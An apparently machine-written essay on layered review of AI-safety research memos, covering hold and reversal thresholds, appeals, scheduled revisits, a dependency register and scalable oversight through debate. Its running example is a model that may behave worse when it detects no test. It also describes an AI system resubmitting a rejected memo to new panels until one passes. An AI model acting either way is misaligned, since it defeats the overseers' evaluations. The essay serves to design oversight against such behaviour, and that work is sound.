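A developer with room for 20 tier 2 reviews a month could first review every memo that supports a release or a similarly serious decision. It could then set aside four places for random samples of unanimous approvals and fill the rest with dissents, requests and new arguments, starting with those that would change a conclusion most. If 9% of unanimous approvals are wrong, a year's 48 samples would contain about four errors, with about a 1% chance of containing none. The developer should keep the four places for random samples even when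 there is a backlog, because the pressure to use them for other reviews will be greatest when tier 1 is passing the most memos.

### When the minority is right

When models split on a judgment, at least one is wrong, but the vote doesn't show which. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the way models argue can show when to side with the minority.

Three models from different companies, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, answered 1,754 questions from six public benchmarks in science, mathematics, common sense and language. Each model had an assigned role, such as a rigorous auditor who resists conformity. The models first answered alone, then discussed each question for two rounds and reported whether they had changed their answers and why. The majority's final answer was right 74.3% of the time.

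The vote split two to one on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of them, or 25.5%. Always siding with the minority would have lowered accuracy sharply, but choosing correctly in every split would have raised it to 84.3%. Even then, about 276 of the majority's 451 errors would have remained, because the minority was also wrong or there was no minority.

He and colleagues trained a classifier built from decision trees to estimate the chance that the minority was right. It used 22 features of each discussion. Ten described how the models argued, such as how often each side endorsed the other's reasoning and whether the minority kept its position. Four described the votes. The other eight were GPT-4o's assessments of the reasoning, such as whether the majority's argument had a logical gap. The classifier overturned the majority only when its estimate passed a threshold, which the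 researchers set separately for each benchmark.

They compared it with GPT-4o acting as a judge, which read the whole discussion and chose a side.

| | Overturned | Correctly | Wrongly | Share correct | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 48 | 39 | 9 | 81.2% | +1.71 points |
| GPT-4o as judge | 164 | 70 | 94 | 42.7% | −1.37 points |
| Always the minority | 686 | 175 | 511 | 25.5% | −19.16 points |

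The model judge found 40% of the correct minorities, compared with the classifier's 22%, but it also overturned so many correct majorities that keeping the majority vote would have been better. He et al. attribute this to blind spots that the judge shared with the models it was judging. The classifier also relied on model judgement, since GPT-4o supplied eight of its features. Without those features, its gain fell only to 1.43 points, so most of the useful information came from how the models behaved during the discussion.

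These results come from questions with known answers, and the classifier needed those answers for its training. It did best on school mathematics, where all 11 of its overturnings were correct. On a test of pronouns, it overturned one answer in 150 splits. The researchers used the same small sets of questions to choose each threshold and to report the results, which probably makes the classifier look better than it is. With a single threshold for all six benchmarks, the best gain was 1.08 points. With only 48 overturnings, the true share of correct ones could plausibly lie between 68% and 90%.

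The study had only three agents, and larger panels can split in more complicated ways. The rate was 25.5% overall but ranged from 14% on the pronoun test to 47% on a test of common sense, and it may not carry over to conceptual work at all. A reviewer who dissents on a memo may be right much more or much less often, so a developer has to measure the rate on its own panels, using memos whose flaws it knows.

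A model judge may do better if it examines only the point of disagreement. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes AgentAuditor, which compares the evidence at the steps where the agents' reasoning diverges. When the majority was wrong and a minority was right, AgentAuditor chose the right answer 65% of the time on school mathematics problems and 82% on problems from a mathematics competition. When the majority was right, AgentAuditor kept the right answer 97% and 92% of the time, respectively. These problems also have definite answers, but the result supports giving tier 2 the disputed claim and the evidence on each side instead of a full transcript.

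### When to hold and when to reverse

He et al. treat overturning a correct judgment and upholding a wrong one as equally bad, so overturning is the better choice once it is right more than half the time. In memo review, the two errors are rarely equally bad, and the higher tier can impose a hold instead of reversing the decision.

Let *p* be the probability that an accepted memo is wrong, *L* the cost of relying on a wrong memo, and *D* the cost of delaying a sound one. Without a hold, the expected loss is *pL*. With a hold, it is (1 − *p*)*D*. The hold is better when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*, which is the same as:

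p > D / (D + L)

If wrongly relying on the memo is ten times as bad as wrongly delaying it, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. The ratio depends on what the memo is for.

| Cost of wrong reliance compared with wrong delay | Hold if the chance of error exceeds | Possible use of the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | Choosing which experiment to run first |
| 10 times | 9.1% | Deciding how closely to monitor a model |
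| 100 times | 1.0% | Releasing the successor model |

By coincidence, 29 errors in 319 unanimous items is also exactly 1 in 11. If memo reviewers were no more reliable than Kohli's panel, even a unanimous approval would only just be enough to avoid a hold at a ratio of ten to one. A split would clearly justify a hold, and so would the lowest rate at which *Minority Sentinel* found the minority correct, 14%.

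In the running example, the outvoted specialist puts the chance that the shared assumption is false at 10%. Suppose the other two reviewers each put it at 1%. The average is 4%, which is too low for a hold at a cost ratio of ten to one but well above the threshold for a release at a hundred to one, so the memo should go on hold even though two of the three reviewers accept it. The recorded probabilities and the cost ratio should therefore determine the hold, without a second vote. Tier 3 should set the ratio in advance, since reviewers could otherwise choose one that gives the result they want.

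The formula treats the harm from delay as fixed, but it usually grows with time. If each month of delay does one unit of harm and wrong reliance does ten, a five-month investigation is worthwhile only if *p* is above 5/15, or 33%. Every hold should therefore name the open question, the person who has to answer it and a date. If the dissent lists "none known" as the evidence that would settle the dispute, the memo should go straight to tier 3.

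A reversal needs more evidence because a hold already prevents most of the harm. Suppose the memo is on hold. Let *h* be the cost of keeping a wrong memo on hold instead of withdrawing it, since people go on investigating it and waiting for it. Let *w* be the cost of withdrawing a sound memo, which includes losing its conclusion and redoing the work that used it. Reversal is better than continuing the hold when:

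p > w / (w + h)

If *w* is four times *h*, the threshold is 80%. If relying on a flawed memo is also ten times as harmful as delaying a sound one, people could use a memo whose chance of error is below 9%, hold one between 9% and 80%, and reverse the approval of one above 80%. The factor of four is a guess, and a developer should replace it with its own estimate.

The classifier's 81% in *Minority Sentinel* would only just meet the threshold for a reversal, by a margin well within the uncertainty. GPT-4o's 43% is far too low for a reversal but high enough for a hold. At ten to one, however, holding all 686 splits would be worthwhile even without the classifier or GPT-4o. It would prevent 175 errors at ten units each and add 511 units of delay if the majority was right in all the other splits. The classifier would be more useful for deciding which held memos to investigate first.

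### How much weight the first decision deserves

The standard of review is how much weight a higher tier gives to the lower tier's judgement. The Ninth Circuit (2022) outlines three standards, each for a different kind of question. It reviews questions of law afresh. It overturns a finding of fact only if it has a "definite and firm conviction" that the trial court made a mistake, so a plausible finding stands even if the appeals judges would have weighed the evidence differently. It gives the trial judge similar latitude on matters that the law leaves to the judge's discretion.

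Appeals courts defer to trial judges on facts partly because trial judges hear the witnesses and can assess their credibility, which appeals judges cannot do from a transcript. Tier 1 models have no such advantage, because tier 2 can read everything they read. But the Ninth Circuit also defers to factual findings based only on written records, and one good reason for tier 2 to do the same in memo review is that repeating all of tier 1's work would take a lot of resources.

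Relative accuracy gives another reason. Suppose two tiers disagree on a yes-or-no question and make independent errors. If the lower tier is right with probability *a* and the higher tier with probability *b*, the chance that the higher tier is right in this dispute is:

b(1 − a) / [b(1 − a) + a(1 − b)]

Three models that each compare a memo's figures with the original study might be right 95% of the time, and a specialist reading quickly might be right 90% of the time. When the specialist disagrees with the models, the specialist is right only 32% of the time. For a difficult inference, the models might be right 70% of the time and tier 2 85% of the time, in which case tier 2 is right in 71% of disputes. A 71% chance of being right is enough to put the memo on hold but not, by itself, enough to reverse the decision. Shared errors make disagreements rarer but do not change which tier is more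 likely to be right when they disagree.

Factual findings should therefore get deferential review. In the ten-study memo, tier 2 could check the memo's account of one randomly chosen study and otherwise accept tier 1's findings. Tier 2 should overturn a finding only if it can point to a passage that contradicts the finding. If the spot check finds an error, tier 1 should check all ten studies again.

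Tier 2 should review tier 1's inferences afresh. Tier 1 overlooked the shared assumption when it concluded that ten reassuring results reduce the risk to 0.02%, and deferring to that conclusion would preserve the mistake. Tier 2 should make its own estimate before it sees the one in the memo's conclusion.

Many sentences combine a fact with an inference. "Study 7 shows that the model behaves well when nobody is watching" contains the fact that the model did nothing harmful in 400 conversations and the inference that it believed nobody was watching. In *Google v. Oracle*, a 2021 copyright case with a similar mixture, the US Supreme Court deferred to the jury on the underlying facts but decided afresh whether they amounted to fair use. If a question cannot be divided, the Ninth Circuit asks whether answering it is mostly legal or mostly factual work. A question whose answer will guide other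 cases usually gets fresh review. By the same reasoning, tier 2 should take a fresh look at any assumption that later memos are likely to reuse.

Tier 3 should decide questions of value afresh and treat any recommendation from tiers 1 or 2 as an argument. This differs from court practice, where appeals judges defer to a trial judge's discretion because the law gives the trial judge the decision. Tiers 1 and 2 have no such authority. A later panel that reviews tier 3's value judgement should defer to it unless the facts have changed. Otherwise, the rules could change whenever the panel's members changed.

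A reviewer who knows the earlier verdict has difficulty judging the case afresh. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested this on messages from a system that checks whether marketing campaigns follow the rules. They gave GPT-4.1 222 messages that an earlier model had classified wrongly. It corrected 21.6% of them when it could not see the earlier label and 11.3% when it could. They also showed it false labels for messages that the earlier model had classified correctly. Of the 167 messages that GPT-4.1 had judged correctly without a label, it changed its answer on 17 (10.2%) to match the false label.

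Telling the model to disregard earlier verdicts prevented the loss of accuracy on those messages. The same instruction did not help in a separate scoring test, where a low earlier score lowered the new one by 0.46 points out of 5 with the instruction and 0.43 without it. Asking the model to reason step by step increased the effect to 0.63. The prompts that showed an earlier verdict also included other details, such as the number of attempts, so the verdict may not explain the whole difference. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving such information out where possible, which supports showing tier 2 the verdict last.

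People have the same weakness, though perhaps to a smaller degree. US appeals courts affirm about 90% of decisions. Edwards (2019), in *Why Appeals Courts Rarely Reverse Lower Courts*, tested whether this is partly a bias by giving cases to law and political science students and randomly varying which side had won in the lower court. The students were more likely to rule for the side that had already won, and Edwards estimates that the bias may raise affirmance rates by as much as 7%.

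Seeing other reviewers' opinions can also distort a judge's ratings. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six model judges rate the same answers with and without the views of other agents. Those views shifted the ratings in different directions for different judges, so no single correction would fix them. Hiding the other views would solve only part of the problem, because without a reference the judges gave a high rating to only 73.3% of answers known to be correct, compared with 97.5% when they could see the benchmark's answer. This is another reason to give tier 2 material that tier 1 did not have.

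### Screening requests and limiting repeated appeals

Shavell says that about three-quarters of appeals in the United States fail, and proposes a cheap preliminary review for uncertain cases. In his example, a full appeal costs $100,000, a preliminary review costs $20,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000. The preliminary review shows that the chance of reversal is either 10%, in which case the appeal ends, or 90%, in which case it goes ahead. With these numbers, it is best to drop appeals whose initial chance of success is below 23%, give a preliminary review to those between 23% and 69%, and send the rest directly to a full appeal, because a preliminary review mostly adds a cost when success is already very likely.

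The same method works for memos. Suppose a full tier 2 review takes 16 hours, a specialist's preliminary check of the objection takes two hours, and a reversal is worth 40 hours. If the check has the same two possible results, the thresholds become 18% and 77%. A shorter check makes screening worthwhile for more appeals. Reviews of high-stakes memos and random samples should skip the check because they are meant to find problems that nobody has described yet.

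People who request appeals don't pay most of the cost. In Shavell's example, the person appealing bears only $40,000 of the $100,000 cost and so gains from any appeal with more than a 16% chance of success, although society gains only above 40%. A fee could discourage appeals that fall between these thresholds. Fees don't affect a model reviewer, but a quota on appeals can serve the same purpose.

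Without limits on appeals and resubmissions, repeated attempts can make a wrong outcome likely even when each review is careful. If each appeal panel has a 10% chance of wrongly reversing a sound decision, and the panels' errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five panels reverses it is 41%. Similarly, if a flawed memo has a 20% chance of passing each panel, an AI system that rewrites it after each rejection and tries five new panels has a 67% chance of getting it through. Shared errors among the panels would lower both figures, but a system that learns from each rejection could raise the second one.

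Four rules would contain the problem. Their numbers are starting points that nobody has tested.

1. Each objection gets one appeal. If several people raise the same point, the coordinator merges their requests in the same way as dissents.
2. A refusal is final, as it is in Shavell's model, unless somebody brings new evidence or an argument that the earlier panel did not consider. New wording doesn't count.
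3. Anyone may lose two appeals a month, and successful appeals are unlimited. All copies of a model share one quota, since it could otherwise get a new one in every session.
4. A resubmitted memo carries its earlier objections and the number of attempts. After two rejections, a person has to approve another try.

A quota could prevent someone who has already lost two appeals from raising urgent evidence. Any staff member should therefore be able to impose a three-day hold on a release memo without using an appeal. One person should not be able to renew that hold, but three days is long enough for a specialist to do the two-hour check.

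## Scheduling later reviews and tracing what a reversal affects

Appeals catch mistakes that somebody notices around the time of a decision. But a memo can become unsound months after a panel accepts it, because new evidence contradicts it or one of its assumptions fails. A revisit is a new review of an accepted memo, started on a set date or after an event.

### Revisits by date and by event

Fixed review dates are useful for gradual changes, such as a slow build-up of contrary results that nobody thinks to report. Four events, each marking a specific change, should bring the review forward.

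| Event | Definition to fix in advance | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| A much better judge model | In the qualification test, it approves at most half as many flawed memos as the current judges | The new model reads the ten-study memo without seeing the old verdict |
| A refuted assumption | An experiment or proof contradicts something the memo assumes | Models of this type turn out to behave differently when they recognise a test |
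| A failed prediction | The memo states a measurable prediction and a date | The memo predicts no attempts to disable monitoring in the first six months, and staff find three |
| A dissent whose test somebody has run | The result matches one of the outcomes described in the dissent | Researchers compare the model's behaviour with and without signs of a test |

A new judge may object to more memos than people can check, so it should start with the memos that support the most serious decisions. If a memo has a dissent, a result in the memo's favour is also useful, because the coordinator can then close the objection.

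### Why the same panel finds little

When the same reviewers review the same material again, they mostly repeat their earlier mistakes. At the error rates and correlations used earlier for pairs of reviewers, a model that rereads a flawed memo it has approved catches the flaw 3.5% of the time, compared with 43% for a different model reading the same memo.

Each revisit should therefore change the reviewers, the material or the question, as a higher tier should. The original panel can still be useful if there is new evidence, but at least one reviewer should be new because people may be reluctant to admit that they were wrong.

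### How long to wait

A simple model gives a starting point for the interval between dated reviews. Let *R* be the cost of a review and *T* the interval in years. Accepted memos become unsound at a rate of λ a year, and an undetected unsound memo costs *h* a year.

Reviews cost *R*/*T* a year. A problem that arises at a random time between two reviews goes unnoticed for *T*/2 on average, so undetected problems cost about λ*hT*/2 a year. The total is:

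R/T + λhT/2

The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives:

T = √(2R / (λh))

If a review takes 8 hours, λ is 0.2 and an undetected unsound memo wastes 400 hours a year, the best interval is √(16/80), or 0.45 years (about five and a half months). Reviews and wasted work then take a total of 36 hours a year, compared with 48 for yearly reviews and 99 for monthly ones. Halving or doubling the best interval raises the total by only 25%, so rough estimates are good enough.

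Medical systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question, offer some evidence about λ because they go out of date as new trials appear. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* (Bashir, Surian and Dunn, 2018) cites an earlier study in which 15% of reviews had signs of important new evidence within one year and 23% within two. That is a rate of roughly 0.15 a year.

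But new evidence often leaves the conclusion unchanged. Bashir and colleagues followed reviews published in 2010 by Cochrane, a leading producer of systematic reviews. Of the 204 that were later updated, only eight reported a changed conclusion, after a median of about three years between versions. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes* gives a range of 3% to 9% for Cochrane updates that changed results or conclusions. Eight in 204 over three years is about 0.013 a year. Lowering λ from 0.15 to 0.013, with the other numbers unchanged, lengthens the interval from six months to 21. AI research probably changes faster than most of medicine, so a developer should replace these figures with its own once it has enough revisits to count.

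### When the formula misleads

The formula is least useful for memos that were wrong from the start, because it treats every memo as sound when accepted. Suppose 10% are already wrong. Over the first five and a half months, an average of 18 hours per memo are lost to those errors, compared with 8 lost to errors that develop during the same period. Waiting to look for existing flaws has no benefit, so a differently designed review should check for them before anyone relies on the memo. For the same reason, a developer estimating λ from its own reversals should exclude those based entirely on evidence that existed when the panel accepted the memo.

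The formula also assumes that every review finds the problem. If each review has an independent chance *d* of finding it, the best interval becomes:

T = √(R / (λh(1/d − 1/2)))

For a panel that catches 3.5% of problems, this means a review every three weeks, or 268 hours a year in total. That estimate is optimistic, because a panel with a fixed blind spot will miss the same problems each time. Using better reviewers would take much less time than reviewing more often.

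Frequent reviews can also lead reviewers to reject sound memos. Natarajan, Harshini and colleagues (2026), in *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature*, warn that repeating a standard statistical analysis at every update makes a false positive more likely. They add that correcting for this matters most when the result triggers a decision. An unfavourable later review should therefore lead first to a hold, and to a reversal only after further checks.

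### Why planned reviews don't happen

Living systematic reviews are medicine's version of scheduled revisits. Their authors promise to keep searching for new studies and update the review as they find them. De Silva, Turner and McDonald (2025), in *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews*, examined 25 such reviews in June 2023. Thirteen had never been updated, and only one of the six with a fixed schedule had kept to it. In the 16 reviews they checked for missing evidence, they found 119 potentially relevant trials that the reviews did not mention, about as many as the 118 already covered.

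This also happened outside Cochrane. Natarajan and colleagues describe a survey of 76 living reviews in which 42% of those with a schedule had gone more than three times the planned interval without an update. None carried a notice that it had been retired.

The authors De Silva and colleagues interviewed blamed editorial delays, lost funding, fading commitment and the work of screening search results. Some believed their conclusions were still current but had no way to tell readers so. A memo should therefore show the dates of its last and next checks.

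*Feasibility and acceptability of living systematic reviews* (Millard, Synnot and colleagues, 2019) reports on a pilot of six living review teams, whose authors spent between five minutes and 32 hours a month on a review. Some teams planned to add new evidence every four or six months regardless of its importance, while others planned to wait until it changed the conclusion.

New evidence does not reliably prompt people to act, either, so somebody has to be responsible for watching for it. Bashir and colleagues found no clear difference in update timing between reviews for which a relevant trial appeared within a year and the rest, although the first group had only 15 reviews. Reviews whose conclusions changed took a median of 48 months to update, against 33 for the others.

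Combining a quick check with an occasional full review can limit the work. The protocol *Trace amine-associated receptor 1 (TAAR1) agonists for psychosis* sets out a check for new evidence every three months and an update only if the findings are likely to change substantially. Suppose a check of a memo takes one hour and notices every problem that a full review would find. The formula gives an interval of about two months between checks. Checks and undetected problems would account for 13 hours a year, and full reviews of the problems found would add less than two, compared with 36 hours for full reviews every five and a half months. Checks that miss problems or raise false alarms would reduce the saving.

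A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so a law that nobody reviews lapses instead of staying in force. The US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive* describes a milder version in medical publishing, where *The BMJ* gives a living review two years, after which its editors and authors should decide whether to continue.

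A sunset clause makes a memo's approval lapse if nobody reviews it, whereas under an ordinary schedule the memo stays approved. People often miss scheduled reviews, so lapsing is the safer default for memos that support serious decisions. The lapse should stop new uses of the memo and send existing decisions to tier 3 rather than reverse them automatically, because automatically shutting down a deployed model could also do harm.

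Renewal can become a formality. Congress set 16 provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Those renewals may have been careful, but renewing a memo should at least require a named person to state what evidence they checked.

### The dependency register

When an assumption fails, the coordinator needs to know which memos used it. A dependency register lists the assumptions and earlier memos that each memo or decision depends on. The entry for the shared assumption in the running example might look like this.

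| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | One stable character governs the model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use |
| Scope | Models trained by the same method as the successor |
| Support | No direct test; one specialist gives a 10% chance that it is false |
| Where it is essential | The interpretation of results in studies 1–10; the 0.02% estimate in Memo 31, the safety assessment |
| Decisions affected | The release, and the plan to let this model help assess its successor |
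| Other support for those conclusions | None |

Suppose the memo passed over the specialist's dissent and the developer released the model. A year later, researchers run the test described in the dissent and find that the model behaves clearly worse when it sees no sign of a test. The coordinator looks up the assumption, puts the ten studies and the safety assessment on hold at the same time, and tells tier 3 about the two decisions.

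The studies' factual findings may still be correct. If the model did nothing harmful in 400 test conversations, that is still true, but it is now only weak evidence about ordinary use. If a scheming model would have passed all ten studies, they provide no evidence about scheming, and the estimated risk goes from 0.02% back to the initial 20%, even before including the new result.

Eleven separate tier 2 reviews would take 176 hours, and each would cover the same question. One panel could settle that question in 16 hours and then spend perhaps an hour on each study.

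Tracing the effects of retractions in medicine takes a lot of work without a register. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) started from 1,330 retracted clinical trials. The researchers searched 82,398 citations and found 847 systematic reviews that had used the trials' data. Sixty trained volunteers extracted the data so that the researchers could recalculate 3,902 combined results without the retracted trials.

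Removing them reversed the direction of 8.4% of the results and changed whether 16.0% were statistically significant. Sixty-eight badly affected reviews had contributed to 157 clinical guideline documents. According to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction.

Most of the results kept their direction, so a memo's presence on the list of dependents is a reason to check it, not to reverse it. The odds of a change in direction were 2.6 times as high for results based on ten trials as for those based on 20 or more. The coordinator should therefore start with memos that have little other support and, when an assumption is in doubt, count the studies that share it as one source.

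### Two hypotheses that failed in October 2026

Theoretical computer scientists recently had to trace the effects of a failed assumption across a whole field. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about *n*² steps. All-pairs shortest paths, or APSP, is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points, and the textbook method takes about *n*³ steps. Researchers had long assumed that no algorithm could lower either exponent.

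They used these hypotheses to argue that other problems were hard. A typical proof, called a reduction, shows that a faster algorithm for some other problem would also give a faster one for 3SUM, so if 3SUM can't be solved faster, neither can the other problem.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses with an algorithm that Anthropic's Claude discovered. The exponent fell from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. These savings are too small to matter in practice, but the hypotheses ruled out any reduction in the exponents.

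Alman and Vassilevska Williams could trace the consequences because published proofs stated the hypothesis they used and showed the direction of each reduction. These consequences depended on the type of link.

| Link to the failed hypothesis | Example | Effect | Equivalent for a memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reductions run both ways | Finding the second-shortest route through a network | The problem now has a faster algorithm | The conclusion is false, so reverse it |
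| A reduction runs only from 3SUM or APSP | Deciding whether three of *n* points lie on a line | The evidence of hardness is gone, but nobody has a faster algorithm | The conclusion has lost its support, so put it on hold |
| The result uses a part of the hypothesis that still stands | Updating the inverse of a changing matrix | The main limits on speed survive | Keep the conclusion and note the narrower assumption |

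The matrix example depended on a related group of conjectures. Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted these only for matrices with one dimension below about *n*^0.12, and they checked which results used that range. The best-known limits were unaffected because they used a dimension of about *n*^0.53, but limits for systems with the fastest queries lost their support. The register needs a scope field because a refutation like this one affects only some of the results that depend on a conjecture.

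Other researchers then looked for new support. In *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems*, Fischer (2026) found that many proofs for geometry problems passed through the same intermediate problem, which asks whether a slanted line can pass through a point on each of three horizontal lines. By using four or more horizontal lines, Fischer based 19 results on a different hypothesis, which concerns finding evenly spaced numbers in a set. This approach did not work for proofs that started directly from 3SUM, such as the one about three points on a line.

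The replacement is also unproved, so relying on it is risky. In the same few weeks, *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) refuted another hypothesis in the field and noted that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about solving logic problems, had also been refuted. Ko (2026), in *Unconditional Boolean Dynamic Lower Bounds from Disjointness*, more safely proved a weaker conclusion without any such hypothesis. The proof covers many problems in which data keep changing, but its minimum running times grow roughly with the square of log *n*, far more slowly than the powers of *n* that earlier arguments had suggested. When a memo is on hold, its author can likewise find another assumption or narrow the conclusion.

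*Exact-Weight Triangle*, an entry in a small online register of open problems last checked in August 2026, lists both hypotheses and notes that one fast algorithm would refute them together. Two months later, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both by solving that problem faster. Another entry, *Beat n^3 / 2^{Omega(sqrt(log n))} for All-Pairs Shortest Paths*, marks APSP as a "hub" because so many other problems depend on it. A developer can likewise use its own register to identify the assumptions with the most dependents and test those first.

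How soon to review an assumption also depends on how much support it has. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a note that the computer scientist Bill Gasarch wrote two years earlier about why people believed the 3SUM hypothesis. The reasons were mainly many failed attempts to find a faster algorithm and Gasarch's own opinion. If an assumption rests only on failed attempts to disprove it, reviewers should revisit it soon after a much more capable model becomes available to try disproving it.

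Memos are harder to trace than these proofs because memo writers may not know what they have assumed. The register contains the stable-character assumption only because a reviewer wrote it down. Dissents and reviewers' explanations for not dissenting should therefore feed into the register, though assumptions that nobody notices will still be missing from it.

### When others have relied on a wrong decision

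Courts consider more than whether an earlier decision was wrong before they overrule it. In *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), the US Supreme Court looked at the quality of the earlier decision's reasoning, how workable its rule was, whether it fitted related decisions, what had changed since, and how far people had relied on it. The Court overruled the decision even though public-sector unions had negotiated contracts based on the old rule. In *Kimble v. Marvel* (2015), the Court kept a much-criticised rule about patent royalties, partly because businesses might have relied on it and Congress could change it.

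Courts can also limit how far back a new rule applies. In *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), the Supreme Court required unanimous juries for serious crimes in state courts. A year later, in *Edwards v. Vannoy*, the Court held that prisoners whose ordinary appeals had ended could not use that rule to challenge their convictions in federal court.

For memos, reliance is a weaker reason to leave a mistake alone. If 30 later memos cite a wrong one, withdrawing it creates more work, but leaving it in place also does more damage. New citations should stop immediately, since stopping them takes little work. Redoing finished work takes much more, so the coordinator should order it only where a wrong result could still cause harm. For example, the approval of a model still in use should be redone, but an old choice between two experiments can usually stand.

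### Whether reopening stops work

One objection is that nobody can build on conclusions that are always open to challenge. Repeated reviews can certainly take too much time. A developer that accepts 100 memos a month has 2,400 after two years. Reviewing each one every five and a half months would take about 43,000 hours a year, the equivalent of 22 full-time jobs.

Most memos don't justify the full review schedule. If an undetected error wastes only 4 hours a year instead of 400, the formula gives an interval of four and a half years. Such a memo needs no scheduled review and can lapse after two years unless somebody wants to use it. If only the two memos a month that reach tier 3 get the full schedule, there are 48 of them after two years, and reviewing them takes about 860 hours a year, less than half of one full-time job.

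Holds can also spread too far. If every hold automatically covered everything downstream, one doubtful assumption could freeze most of the developer's research. A hold should pass to another memo only where the register marks the link as essential and lists no other adequate support for that memo. People can still use a held memo to plan cheap experiments if tier 3 allows it and the memo is marked as on hold.

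Some interruption is still worth accepting because some decisions can't be undone after deployment. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can't recall the copies. A review six months later can at best limit further harm.

For these decisions, the most valuable time to review a memo again is just before the irreversible step. At a λ of 0.2, a memo that was sound when accepted has a 1% chance of having become unsound after only 18 days. That is enough to justify a hold if wrongly relying on a memo is 100 times as bad as wrongly delaying it. Tier 3 should therefore include a fresh check of the memo and its essential assumptions within the two weeks before a release. The developer can also keep the decision reversible for longer, for example by offering the model through its own servers, where it can still withdraw access, before publishing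 the weights.

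## Comparing layered review with debate and other scalable oversight methods

Debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other and a judge picks the winner, is the best-studied way for weaker judges to supervise stronger AI systems. It has mathematical guarantees and a growing body of experiments, while layered review has no guarantees and nobody has tested it as a whole. But debate was intended mainly for training AI systems, and its theory takes for granted the step at which the ten-study memo goes wrong.

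### How debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as a game for questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. After training, the developer can use a system's answers without holding debates.

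Suppose the debate is about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of passports, but can now decide based on one checkable fact.

Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent needs to find only one part that fails. A debate can therefore be short. It follows a single line of argument to the most doubtful point, and a debater who switches to a new argument partway through loses.

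Irving and colleagues support the claim with an analogy from the theory of computation. The judge is a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If one AI system proposes an answer and the program checks it, the program can settle the questions in a class called NP. With two perfect debaters, the same program can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP.

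For example, Alice states how many primes there are below a million and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is also wrong, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that number is prime.

In a small experiment, a program tried to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them. The liar had to name one false digit in advance. When the liar could switch digits during the debate, accuracy fell to 74.4%. This is a reason to make each memo argue for one stated conclusion.

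Irving and colleagues also gave reasons to doubt that debate will work. People tend to accept arguments for things they already believe, so they may reject a true answer even after a good debate. Arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence also cause difficulty, because a debater can attack one piece without affecting the whole. To address this, they proposed that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack only overconfidence.

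### When nobody can find the flaw

The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate, which is known as the obfuscated-arguments problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the obfuscated arguments problem with a large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but there is no known fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater says that it is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which, so it will probably challenge a true one and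 lose.

A long memo can have the same structure without any dishonesty. Reviewers may be sure that a conclusion drawn from 300 studies is too strong but unable to say which study is at fault.

Prover-estimator debate removes the need to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, states an answer, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims, and Bob assigns probabilities to them.
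3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They then repeat the process with that subclaim.
4. At the last level, a human judges what remains. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she said correctly in which direction he was wrong.

If one of 100 subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob gives each a 1% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only one percentage point and she gains almost nothing. The smaller steps between levels also carry rewards, which grow in later rounds so that an honest prover can make up for early losses.

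Bob can also defeat a true claim by spreading small doubts over many subclaims. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires stability, which means that small errors in the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, an argument is ρ-stable when:

Pr(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρε

Suppose a claim holds if most studies find that a drug works, and two-thirds of them do. Overturning the majority would take errors in a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4.

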